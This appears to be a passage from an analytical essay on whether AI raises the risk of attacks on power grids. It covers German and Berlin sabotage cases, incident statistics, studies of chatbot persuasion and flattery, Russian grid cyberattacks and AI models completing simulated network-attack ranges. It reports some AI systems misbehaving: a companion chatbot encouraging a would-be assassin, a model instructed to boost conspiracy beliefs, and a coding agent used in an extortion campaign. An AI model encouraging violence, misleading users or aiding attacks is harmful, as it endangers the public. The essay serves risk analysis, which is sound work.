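The FBI's arrests show how coordination fails, but they may exaggerate how many attacks its failure stopped. A person who talks about an attack to an informant may never have carried it out alone, and a helper who turns out to be an agent may have supplied some of the encouragement that a real accomplice would have. On the other hand, someone who loses patience with unreliable helpers might go ahead without them.

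### One suspect and two ends of Germany

The German attacks of September 2026 looked at first like the work of an organisation. On 1 September, an attack near a substation in Brandenburg, close to the Polish border, was followed within hours by another near Bergheim, in the far west of Germany. The first took one generating unit offline, and the second took five units offline elsewhere. Those five had a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts, although Balkan Green Energy News reports that they were producing about 3,000 at the time.

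The attacks caused considerable disruption for the power companies, but no customers lost power. The operator of the western transmission network said that supply had never been at risk. Several of the units near Bergheim stayed out of service for days, according to Connor (2026), in *Germany*, a report for the broadcaster DW.

Associated Press' *Germany probes suspected sabotage after disruption at 2 power substations* (2026) said that the authorities were considering a foreign power or left-wing extremists as possible culprits, and did not yet know whether the two incidents were connected. The suspicion of a state was understandable because, on the day of the attacks, the German government had blamed Russia for an attempted drone attack on Leipzig/Halle Airport in August, which the Kremlin denied.

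By Friday 4 September, the federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, was speaking of a single activist with a climate motive. The next day, prosecutors in Saxony asked the public for help with two more attacks (Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Dresden, *Angriffe auf elektrische Infrastruktur in Sachsen*, 2026). The appeal concerned one 48-year-old German man, whom police arrested without resistance on 8 September near the Weisweiler power station in western Germany.

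Investigators believe one determined person caused two incidents that happened hours apart at opposite ends of a country, though the incidents had seemed to require a team. If they are right, apparent coordination is weak evidence that an attacker had accomplices, just as a large outage is weak evidence that an attacker had training.

### How far the lone-attacker account goes

On the day of the arrest, Herbert Reul, the interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, told reporters that "at the moment everything speaks for him having acted alone" (Associated Press, 2026). Brandenburg's interior minister called the suspect a lone troublemaker. A commentator in the regional newspaper MOZ was less sure, and asked in *Zu Ermittlungen zum Angriff auf Stromleitungen* whether more lay behind the attacks.

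Federal prosecutors took over the case on 10 September. They were investigating sabotage against the constitutional order and disruption of public services, each in both attempted and completed form. Großwald's *Federal Prosecutor Takes Over the Grid-Sabotage Case as Constitutional Sabotage* (2026) reports that they alleged no foreign direction. The sabotage offence, section 88 of the German criminal code, covers both the ringleaders of a group and individuals who act without one, so the charge does not show whether anybody helped the suspect.

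In October an investigating judge at the Federal Court of Justice ordered the suspect kept in custody under a warrant. Prosecutors said the attacks were presumably meant to cause large-scale blackouts, according to a report from the news agency dpa carried by BÖRSE ONLINE. In the statements reported there, they mentioned neither accomplices nor AI.

Prosecutors haven't mentioned AI, but he may still have used it. More than a billion people were using AI by September 2026, and prosecutors have little reason to say whether a suspect consulted a chatbot. If the allegations are true, the case is good evidence that one person can disrupt a grid, but weaker evidence of what one person can do without AI. The American attacks of 2013 and 2022 are better evidence for that.

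The case gives a rough idea of how often a lone attacker succeeds. Reports describe attacks or attempts in at least five places, and Connor says the method appears to have worked in at least two cases. If the other three failed, the success rate was 40%, so better execution could have produced at most 2.5 times as many successes. More successes with the same result would have added no customer-hours.

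He allegedly intended to make many more attempts. Reul told a committee of the state parliament that police had found a notebook with notes on more than 160 past and possible targets, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Über 160 Sabotageziele?*. Nobody knows how many of the possible targets he would have attacked. Still, for a lone attacker who stays free, the number of attempts could matter more than whether any single attempt succeeds.

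The series ended because the attacker was discovered after the first attacks. Several media organisations had received letters claiming responsibility, which Dobrindt said contained knowledge only the perpetrator could have. ntv's *Der Strom-Saboteur wollte erkannt und gefunden werden* (2026) reports that 1,700 officers joined the hunt, but two young motorway officers who were not part of it found him. Its headline quotes the view that he wanted to be recognised and found.

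If that view is right, his arrest a week after the first attacks is weak evidence of how quickly police would catch someone who wanted to stay hidden. Nobody has been charged over the Moore County attack after four years. Still, the case illustrates that working alone removes the accomplice who might warn the police before an attack, but does much less to reduce the traces and publicity that follow one, which limit how many attempts the same person can make.

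The coordination part of premise 3 looks weak for attacks of this size. One person can apparently carry them out, and the two disrupted American plots show only that people who look for partners may expose themselves. The need to coordinate may still hold back people who cannot or will not act alone, but nobody knows how many such people there are. If there are few, premise 3 has to rest almost entirely on willingness.

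### What an AI system could replace

Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to combine a human adviser's adaptability with the secrecy of working alone. The adaptability is plausible for desk work, since an AI system can look things up, compare options and draft a plan. Unlike a human adviser, it doesn't have to be recruited or persuaded to share a political cause, and prosecutors can't use a criminal record to pressure it into giving evidence.

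This matters most to someone who would otherwise have asked strangers for that kind of help. In the Baltimore case, the FBI learned about the plot through a person who seemed to be a useful contact. A would-be attacker who takes the same questions to a chatbot gives an informant one fewer opportunity. The uplift would come from avoiding that contact, so a test comparing the chatbot's answers with a search engine's would not detect it.

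But an AI system can't keep watch at the site, help with the physical work, or drive anyone home. Public accounts of the burglaries include little about how the men planned their attacks, though they suggest that accomplices in small physical attacks contribute a good deal simply by being there. An attacker who wanted that kind of help would still have to find a person and trust them.

AI's effect on the other parts of coordination is mixed. It could help a group divide its work or keep to a timetable, but it would not make the members more trustworthy. It might even make a larger group seem manageable and lead its leader to recruit more people, each of whom could expose the plan. A chatbot might also provide the encouragement that people get from accomplices, but that would affect willingness to attack more than organisation.

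AI can replace much more of a team when all the work happens on computers. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a cybercriminal had used its coding agent in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, and argued that AI was letting individuals do what had previously taken a team. We can learn little about physical sabotage from this case, but it makes premise 4, that AI mainly supplies knowledge, hard to defend.

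### A helper whose provider may be watching

The second half of the claim, that AI preserves the secrecy of working alone, depends on who runs the system. Using a commercial chatbot endangers secrecy somewhat as adding a recruit would, because every request goes to a company that may keep a record, refuse to help, close the account or call the police.

Suppose that AI replaces two of five recruits. By the earlier arithmetic, this raises the chance of secrecy from 59% to 73%. If there is a 5% chance that the AI provider exposes the plan, the overall chance of secrecy falls to 69%, so the attacker is still better off. If the provider's chance of exposing the plan is 19%, the advantage disappears, because the provider is then as likely to expose it as the two recruits combined.

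Someone who would have worked alone anyway, by contrast, has no recruits to replace, so using a commercial chatbot brings no added secrecy and creates a new risk of exposure. The chatbot would help such a person only if it improved or sped up their work enough to outweigh that risk. The claim that AI gives attackers the secrecy of working alone is therefore true mainly of people who would otherwise have worked with others.

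Nobody has published a good estimate of how often providers notice a person who is planning violence. Public cases show that noticing does not always prevent an attack. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user in British Columbia over violent content. Staff considered telling the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold for a referral. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI later found that the user had opened a second account after the ban.

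The case had nothing to do with power grids, but it shows three separate outcomes that companies sometimes blur in their statements: the provider detected something, closed an account, and did not alert anyone who could intervene. A ban takes away one source of help, while an informant who hears the same thing can lead the police to a person. This is why recruiting did so much damage to the Baltimore plotters' plans, whereas a ban may not set an attacker back at all.

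A lower threshold for calling the police catches more attackers, but it also sends officers to the homes of more people who were only angry or writing fiction. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it might refer cases to the police when its human reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. A threat is hard to call imminent when the plan could take months to prepare. After the shooting, the company said it had changed its approach and would have referred the account under the new rules.

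In other cases the provider apparently raised no alarm. After a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, police said their investigation had found that he used ChatGPT while preparing. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings about harmful or illegal activity. He may well have been able to find the same information elsewhere, but that leaves open whether anyone at the company could have recognised what his requests were for.

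Anthropic did somewhat better in its extortion case. It detected the campaign, banned the accounts and shared information with the authorities, but by then the attacker had already reached many of the victims. A provider can also see more of an extortion campaign run by computer than of a physical attack, because the AI system does the criminal work itself. A person preparing sabotage might ask only a few questions, and many of them would look like a student's or an engineer's.

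Chat records can also help the police after an attack, as phone location data did with the Christmas burglars. Used this way, they could prevent the next attempt but not the first. None of this applies to a model that people can download and run on their own computers, since no company sees the conversation. Such a model is much more like a silent accomplice, and its help is limited by how capable it is.

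## Why so few people attack the grid

If one or two people with little training can attack a substation, the sceptical argument has to be that attacks are rare because hardly anyone wants to carry them out. This is plausible, but nobody can observe willingness directly, and the main evidence that few people are willing is that attacks are rare. The argument therefore depends on how rare they are, which is hard to determine.

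### What the incident counts include

Headline figures make attacks on the grid look common. The electricity industry reported more than 3,500 physical security breaches for 2025, nearly ten a day. Reported attacks rose 71% from 2021 to 2022 in figures from the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), through which North American utilities share security information, and 77% in the US Department of Energy's.

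Most of these incidents were probably not attempts to cut off anyone's power. The Department of Energy's count includes assaults, intrusions, vandalism, theft and suspicious activity, according to *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025), a review by WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western North American grid. A copper theft therefore counts the same as an attempt to black out a town. Very few of the western incidents in 2024 led to a loss of supply or affected the grid in any other way.

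E-ISAC keeps its own count and grades each event from Level 0 to Level 3. According to WECC, the vast majority of events in 2024 were Level 1, meaning crimes that had no effect on the grid, and much less than 1% were Level 3. If that share held for the 3,500 breaches of 2025, fewer than 35 were Level 3.

Trends are even harder to interpret than totals. The Department of Energy's count for the western grid rose from 107 incidents in 2023 to 220 in 2024, mostly because one company had started to report many more minor incidents. Reports to E-ISAC are voluntary, as its chief executive told Congress in *Testimony of Michael Ball* (Ball, 2025), so that count can also rise because utilities report more. The increases of 2022 may well have been real, since the Moore County attack and the north-western burglaries happened that year, but publicity about them would also have made utilities more willing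 to report minor damage, such as a broken fence.

The most useful data are confidential. WaterISAC's *E-ISAC Physical Security Report* (2026) covers the 2024 and 2025 incidents that affected the grid, which is close to what an outsider would want to count. But WaterISAC, the security information centre for American water utilities, restricts who may read it. It has a decent reason to do so, because a list of successful attacks would interest attackers too.

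In November 2026 two members of Berlin's parliament asked how many attacks on energy, rail and telecommunications the city's police had recorded since 2020. The city government replied that the police have no definition of "sabotage" to search for and can retrieve only cases with a suspected political motive (Kohler and Vallendar, 2026, *Linksextremistischer Brandanschlag auf die Stromversorgung in der Nacht zum 5. Oktober 2026*). Berlin's figures would therefore leave out the Washington burglars, who would appear in the American statistics. The Berlin police also count a case as soon as they learn of it and may reclassify it later.

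The argument about willingness depends on how many people deliberately try to cut off power, and nobody publishes that number. Based on the E-ISAC grades and the cases that reach the news, it seems closer to dozens a year in North America than thousands, but that is a guess from incomplete data.

### The argument from rarity

If there are 35 attackers a year and all are American, they make up about one in seven million of the country's roughly 260 million adults. If one adult in 100,000 made an attempt each year, there would be 2,600 attempts. The country has tens of thousands of substations, and people with no known training have cut off power to thousands of customers. Since targets and means are not scarce, the sceptic concludes that few people want to attack the grid.

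The political scientist John Mueller made much the same argument about terrorism in general. In a 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he asked why, if attacks were so easy, terrorists had not carried out more of them in the United States since 2001. He thought the most reasonable explanation was that the country contained almost no terrorists. The sociologist Charles Kurzman reached a similar conclusion about Islamist violence in *The Missing Martyrs* (2011). He estimated that Islamist groups had recruited fewer than one in 100,000 of the world's Muslims since 2001, despite years of effort.

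In their research on radicalisation, the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko treat radical opinion and radical action as separate, because the great majority of people who think political violence is justified never commit any, and some who commit it had no strong ideology beforehand. So attacks may be rare even if many people are angry, because few of those who approve of an attack go on to carry one out.

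But the rarity of attacks doesn't show how many people might carry one out. Suppose there are ten attacks a year. They might come from ten people who are certain to attack, or from a thousand who each have a 1% chance of attacking, and the public record would look the same. If something raised that 1% to 2%, the thousand would carry out twice as many attacks, whereas the ten could hardly become more willing. The research on opinion and action suggests that the second case may be nearer the truth, though sceptics usually assume the first.

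One rival explanation is that people want to attack but fear prison. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of arrest deters people more than the length of the sentence does. Police arrested the Christmas burglars within days, but nobody has faced charges over Metcalf or Moore County. Someone who knew only about those two cases might expect to get away with an attack, but most people have probably never looked into it and assume that the police would find them.

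Deterrence is partly compatible with premise 3, because motivation, as defined here, includes accepting the risks. But it changes what AI would have to do. Someone held back only by fear needs no new beliefs except that they would get away with it, whether or not that is true.

People may also never have thought of the grid as a target, but this explanation has been less convincing since December 2022, when the Moore County attack made national news. The Christmas burglaries followed three weeks later, which might be imitation or coincidence, and Ball warned Congress that media attention can make methods of attack more widely known. Still, if ignorance had been the main obstacle, attacks on the scale of Moore County should have become common after so much coverage, and they have not.

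A preference for other targets seems to me the most troublesome rival for the sceptic.

Violent people often want to kill or to be seen, and a blackout offers them no particular victim and little recognition. The FBI counted 48 active-shooter incidents in 2023 and 24 in 2024, so the United States does not lack people who are prepared to commit serious violence and accept the consequences. If these people just prefer other targets, grid attackers are rare because of taste and fashion, which can change faster than the number of violent people.

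Around 2000, guerrilla groups in Colombia damaged hundreds of transmission towers a year. The towers were not unusually easy to damage, and the guerrillas had no technology that other people lacked. They had a reason to attack the grid, but they also controlled territory, which made arrest unlikely, so the case can't separate the effect of motive from the effect of weak deterrence. It suggests, though, that people's willingness to attack, including their willingness to accept risk, can change the number of attacks enormously while the required knowledge stays the same.

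### What the known attackers wanted

The motives on the public record have little in common. The north-western burglars wanted money, and the Christmas attacks paid almost nothing. People with this motive should be less likely to attack if they expect to make little, so an honest adviser, human or AI, might have talked the burglars out of it by telling them how little they would make.

Violent far-right groups have had a more ambitious aim, the collapse of society, and the Baltimore plotters belonged to that movement. But the far right accounts for few of the attacks that prosecutors have solved. Its followers may talk more than they act, or the FBI may be good at finding them.

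In Germany, suspicion falls mostly on the far left. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Gezielte Angriffe auf Stromnetz* (2026) reports that the domestic intelligence services attribute a series of attacks on power and rail infrastructure to left-wing extremists. The usual themes are climate change, capitalism and, increasingly, technology and arms companies. The man arrested in September 2026 is also thought to have had a climate motive. Ball told Congress that two anarchist groups claimed a series of sabotage incidents in France in May 2025. But a motive can take a long time to establish. In June, Rhein-Zeitung's *Anschläge auf die Stromversorgung in Deutschland* (2026) listed recent attacks after a night-time blackout in Reutlingen, in the south-west, but could only say that the blackout recalled the earlier ones in Berlin.

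Deutschlandfunk's *Sabotage in neuer Dimension* (2026) reports that German sabotage investigations focus on state actors, above all Russia, and left-wing extremists. Officials sometimes suspect a state too early, as some did before the German arrest of September 2026.

A state can pay people to carry out attacks they would otherwise have no wish to make, and a count of committed extremists would leave these people out. In 2025 a British court jailed Dylan Earl for 17 years for organising an arson attack on a London warehouse on behalf of Russia's Wagner Group. The case didn't involve a power grid, but it shows that people may attack for money rather than belief.

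### The Berlin attacks

Berlin has had three publicised attacks on its electricity supply in about thirteen months. In September 2025, an attack near the Adlershof technology park cut off about 50,000 homes and businesses, some for about 60 hours. *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) gives a damage estimate of up to €70 million. An anonymous letter described the attack as an anarchist strike against the technology and arms companies in the park.

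The second attack, on 3 January 2026, caused the city's longest outage since 1945. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that the outage affected about 45,000 households, or 100,000 people, and more than 2,200 businesses. Many people lost their heating as well as their electricity in freezing weather. *German prosecutors launch terrorism probe into far-left attack behind Berlin blackout* (Müller, 2026) reports that the outage affected 74 care homes and that the authorities evacuated several hundred people.

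Three days later, about 24,700 households and 1,120 businesses still had no power, according to DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026). About 20 schools were closed. The city kept swimming pools open around the clock so that people could shower and warm up, used parked buses as heated shelters, and agreed to pay for hotel rooms. Soldiers helped with logistics and refuelled emergency generators. Engineers finished a temporary repair on 7 January.

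A far-left group calling itself Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed the attack online, and the authorities judged the claim authentic. The group said it was aiming at the fossil fuel economy, and Müller reports that it named a gas-fired power station as the target. The attack mostly hurt residents, including the sick and the elderly. Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, said the attackers had knowingly accepted this. Criticism of how Wegner handled the crisis did him lasting damage, and he later gave up leading his party into the September election.

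The third attack, on the night of 4 October 2026, was much smaller, cutting power to nineteen businesses for 106 minutes. A previously unknown group, "Children of Wrath", claimed it in a letter, where it named three companies as makers of products with both civilian and military uses and referred to the January attack. The Berlin government would not say whether it considered the letter genuine, but the police were treating the motive as left-wing.

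| Attack | Who lost power | Longest outage | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About 50,000 homes and businesses | About 60 hours | At most 3 million customer-hours |
| January 2026 | About 45,000 homes and 2,200 businesses | More than four days | 1.9 to 5.4 million customer-hours |
| October 2026 | 19 businesses | 106 minutes | About 34 customer-hours |

The lower figure for January includes only the customers who were still without power after three days. The upper figure is based on the assumption that all customers were without power until the end of 7 January. Even by the lower figure, the January attack did more than 50,000 times as much harm as the October one. The stated motives were broadly similar, so willingness may explain why somebody attacked but explains almost nothing about how much harm the attack did.

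The investigations have moved slowly. Koch-Klaucke's *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin* (2026) reported on 16 July 2026 that federal police had checked hundreds of tips about the January attack without a breakthrough. Four days later Mandurino, citing the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, reported that they had identified suspects, but gave no details. In the Adlershof case, police searched 17 flats and other premises in March, and the suspects have gone to court over the devices seized. The four suspects, aged 28 to 36, were still under investigation a year after the attack, according to dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026).

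Progress may be slow partly because of how Vulkangruppe is organised. OSW describes the group, active since 2011, as scattered cells with no hierarchy, which gives the police few connections to follow. OSW also reports that German security services thought foreign involvement unlikely.

Berlin also allows a rough check on the argument from rarity. The city's domestic intelligence service estimates that its violence-oriented far left has 650 people. If each of the three attacks took four people, as investigators suspect of the first, then twelve people were involved, or fewer than 2% of the 650. The attackers may not be among the 650, the same people may have taken part more than once, and the police probably know of smaller attacks that this count leaves out. Still, the result fits a fairly large group of sympathisers, nearly all of whom never attack the grid, better than it fits a handful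 of fanatics with no supporters.

### The Nevada attack

In February 2026 a 23-year-old man travelled from New York to Nevada and attacked a substation in Boulder City. He did no significant damage to its critical parts, and nobody lost power. He died at the scene, apparently by suicide. WaterISAC's *Violent Extremist Targets Electric Substation in Nevada* (2026) says police called the attack a terrorism-related event.

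His motive is unclear. He had reportedly told his family that he wanted to get on the news. Police found books from several extremist traditions, including white supremacist, anti-government and left-wing ones, and WaterISAC infers that a mixture of them drove him. Ideology may also have mattered little, and he may have wanted attention and a way to die. A long sentence or a high chance of arrest would not deter someone with those aims.

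The case counts somewhat against the idea that violent people reliably prefer other targets. He wanted publicity, yet he chose a substation in the desert over many more visible places. WaterISAC also believes that energy is very likely the most targeted sector, and that threats, plots and attacks against electricity infrastructure have increased significantly since at least 2019. If so, the preference for other targets may have begun to weaken before chatbots were widely used.

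### Can AI make people more willing?

Experiments on persuasion give some reason to doubt the sceptical argument's assumption that AI doesn't affect people's willingness to attack. The largest, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and did change opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it to use particular strategies did so by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

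Those models were trying to persuade, whereas a commercial chatbot is more likely to agree with what the user already thinks. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, Steve Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that short conversations with a flattering, agreeable chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it unbiased, which is discouraging because people choose which chatbot they use.

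There is also good evidence that AI can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using facts that addressed their specific reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. In a 2025 follow-up with 955 people, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to a human expert. This made no significant difference, so the arguments seem to have changed people's minds, rather than any special trust in machines.

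In early 2026, Costello and another group of colleagues published experiments in which 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and its ordinary safeguards made little difference. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at misleading people. These results suggest that whether AI radicalises or moderates people depends on what its developers and users make it do, rather than on any built-in tendency.

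It is unclear how much of this applies to sabotage. The experiments measured opinions, mostly among ordinary survey participants, and research on radicalisation suggests that many more people hold radical opinions than act on them. The experiments also measured averages, while attacks come from a few extreme individuals. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are willing to attack a grid. If the chatbot makes one user in a million newly willing, it doubles the number of potential attackers. An experiment with 77,000 participants would include, on average, 0.08 such people. If the chatbot also dissuades half of the original 100, the total is 150, which is still an increase, but somewhat different guesses would give a decrease. We cannot learn which guesses are right from a persuasion experiment of any realistic size.

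Individual cases are more vivid but also hard to interpret. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, which had encouraged him, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. But earlier in 2021, before he created the chatbot, he had applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. The chatbot probably strengthened his resolve, but it is impossible to know whether he would have given up without it.

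AI could also make people more willing to attack without changing what they believe in, by making an attack seem feasible. Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots led people to rate themselves more highly on traits such as intelligence. Rating oneself highly is far from planning a crime, but a similar boost might tip someone who is angry enough to attack and doubts only their own competence. Since their confidence could rise without their skill improving, the likely result is more attempts, many of them poorly executed. A franker chatbot could discourage such a person by telling them that the plan won't work and will probably end in prison.

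The remaining possibility is that AI itself becomes a reason to attack. The claims of responsibility in Berlin suggest this. The Adlershof letter complained about technology companies, and German press reports said the January letter objected to the electricity used by data centres and AI. The October letter, if genuine, was directed at makers of electronics and measuring equipment. OSW also attributes a March 2024 attack that cut power to Tesla's factory near Berlin to Vulkangruppe. The group has been active since 2011, so it plainly didn't need AI as a motive and may only have added it to its existing complaints. Attacks motivated by AI from people with no previous involvement in sabotage would be stronger evidence, but so far the public record on grid attacks has little about such people.

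This last effect is not part of marginal uplift, because it doesn't depend on the attacker having access to AI. Someone who hates data centres may refuse on principle to use a chatbot. Model safeguards would not reduce the number of such people, and an uplift evaluation would not detect them, but they would still add to the first factor in the formula, the number of people willing to attack.

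## Cyberattacks on power grids

Premise 5 of the sceptical argument depends on small physical attacks being a fair guide to cyberattacks. Operators run much of a modern grid remotely through industrial control systems, the computers that control equipment such as turbines, pumps and switches. A hacker who can access those computers might cut off customers' power without going near a substation. This has happened very rarely. The well-documented cases are all in Ukraine, and investigators have blamed Russian state hackers for every one.

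### Attacks in Ukraine and Poland

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attributes the attack to the Russian state. Company staff told investigators that the three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other and that several people took part remotely. The intruders had also entered three other organisations but did not affect their operations.

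The attackers had started studying the companies' systems about six months earlier, according to *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, the law firm Hunton's summary of the analysis by E-ISAC and the security training institute SANS. Most accounts say the outages lasted between one and six hours, depending on the area.

A second attack, on 17 December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for a little over an hour. The city lost about a fifth of the power it was using at that time of night. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of operations that included both blackouts. ASIS's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, from an association of security professionals, describes the consequences of the two attacks as similar, but the second outage was much shorter.

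The 2016 attackers had written software specifically for grid equipment. ESET, the Slovak security company that analysed it, thought it very unlikely that anyone could have written and tested it without access to such equipment. In a 2019 analysis for the security company Dragos, Joe Slowik argued that the attackers had tried to cause lasting physical damage but failed because of their own mistakes. If he is right, even a state team with a year's experience of attacking grids did not know enough to cause such damage.

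In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian officials announced that they had stopped another attack on an energy company, which they attributed to the same military intelligence hackers. The intruders had been in the company's network since at least February. Officials said the attack would have cut power to about two million people. *MIT Technology Review* reported that an earlier government document described nine substations as temporarily switched off, but officials called that document preliminary and mistaken.

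According to the security company Mandiant, the same group did cause an outage that October, while Russian missiles were hitting Ukrainian infrastructure. Mandiant did not publish how many customers lost power or for how long. It estimated that the hackers had been in the control system for up to three months and might have developed the attack in as little as two months. Preparation may therefore have been getting quicker before AI could have helped much. If later attacks also take less time to prepare, some of the improvement could come from practice rather than AI.

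The most recent attack on this scale was in Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer security incidents, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, defensive software blocked the attack after a long infiltration, and nobody lost heat.

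The attacks did affect generation, contrary to early accounts. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack on a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. A steam turbine stopped, and for a short time the plant could not produce heat and electricity together as it normally does. Staff responded quickly enough to keep customers supplied with heat. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in.

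Investigators have pointed to different Russian hackers. CERT Polska found a large overlap with the infrastructure of one group, which *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. ESET had pointed, with medium confidence, to the military intelligence hackers blamed for the Ukrainian attacks. According to ASIS, Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that Russian intelligence services may have been involved but offered no hard evidence.

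| Attack | Attributed to | Known preparation | Customers who lost power | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Russian state | About six months | About 225,000 | One to six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Russian military intelligence | Months | Part of Kyiv, no official count | A little over an hour |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | Russian military intelligence | Six weeks or more | None, by the official account | None |
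| Ukraine, October 2022 | Russian military intelligence | Two to three months | Not published | Not published |
| Poland, December 2025 | Russian state hackers, group disputed | "Long-term" | None | None |

### Whether these attacks needed experts

The attackers needed a much wider range of skills than the burglars in Washington did. They had to enter a company's network, stay there undetected for weeks or months, and learn how the company ran its equipment. They had to affect industrial machinery as well as office computers, which CERT Polska says is rare in publicly described attacks. The 2015 and 2025 attacks also required people to act against several sites on the same day.

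As with the possible insider at Moore County, the fact that experts carried out an attack doesn't prove that it needed experts. Attempts by less expert attackers are better evidence. Activist hackers often go after poorly protected industrial equipment, according to guidance from seven governments that ASIS quotes. Criminal hackers far outnumber state teams, and some extort money from utilities. Many people are therefore willing to break into infrastructure, but no amateur or criminal group is publicly known to have caused a blackout like the one in 2015.

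This differs from the physical attacks, where people with no known training cut off thousands of customers. Fear of retaliation might explain part of the difference, since criminals who cause a national blackout can expect more attention from governments than those who lock up a company's files. But activist hackers seek attention, and they have mostly caused only nuisances. Most plausibly, knowledge and coordination limit who can black out a city by hacking, so premise 2 fails for cyberattacks even if it holds for burglars.

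States seem to be limited by their willingness to attack. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes a years-long campaign whose targets included American power companies. ASIS cites Dragos's finding that the groups behind the 2015 and 2016 blackouts are still probing industrial equipment in the United States, though Dragos adds that probing does not mean an attack is imminent. If states with this much skill and patience have not blacked out an American city, they have probably chosen not to. That fits GovAI's suggestion that fear of retaliation restrains the most capable attackers.

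State teams are also much less likely than the Baltimore plotters to be exposed through recruiting. Replacing some of a team's members with an AI system would save money but add little secrecy.

The formula for expected harm limits how much AI could add to state attacks by making them succeed more often. Three of the five state operations described here cut off customers. If all five had, there would have been about 1.7 times as many blackouts (5 ÷ 3). The true limit is probably higher, because failed operations often stay secret. AI could increase the harm from amateurs by a much larger factor, because their known success rate is close to zero, but only if it can supply most of what a state team has.

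### Comparing the harm

State hackers have so far done less harm to customers than the worst low-tech attacks. In the 2015 attack, 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours, which is a total of between 225,000 and 1.35 million customer-hours. The Berlin outage of January 2026 came to between 1.9 and 5.4 million customer-hours.

Berlin's loss was therefore between 1.4 and 24 times as large as Ukraine's, though the attack cut off only about a fifth as many customers. The loss was larger because the outage lasted longer. Berlin's customers were without power for at least 40 hours on average, because engineers had to repair physical damage in freezing weather. In Ukraine, staff restored supply by hand at the substations, since most of the equipment that carried the electricity still worked.

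The 2016 attack was smaller still. If Kyiv had about a million electricity customers and those who lost power used an average amount, the attack cut off about 200,000 customers. At an hour and a quarter each, the loss was about 250,000 customer-hours.

These bounds are rough. The calculation counts a flat and a factory as one customer each. It ignores the cold, the care homes, and the constraints the Ukrainian companies were still working under when CISA's investigators visited. It also compares the worst hacking blackout with one of the worst low-tech attacks. Berlin's small attack of October 2026, for example, did far less harm than either of the Ukrainian outages.

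The ranking could also easily change. If the 2015 outage had lasted a little over eight hours for everyone, it would have matched the lower estimate for Berlin, and if it had lasted 24 hours, it would have matched the upper one. The attack that Ukraine stopped in April 2022 might have been as harmful as the one in Berlin. If it had cut power for six hours to two million people, or about 900,000 customers at Berlin's ratio of people to households, the outage would have totaled 5.4 million customer-hours.

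Burglars and activists with no state backing have done at least as much harm to electricity customers as hackers have. This is evidence about past harm, but it doesn't support premise 5, because the factors that kept cyberattacks rare and short differ from those that limit physical attacks.

### AI on simulated networks

AI might now supply the knowledge that amateur attackers lacked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' attack skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

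By December, two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. The institute had spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. It had stronger defences and, unlike the institute's earlier ranges, no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

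GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run overall took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

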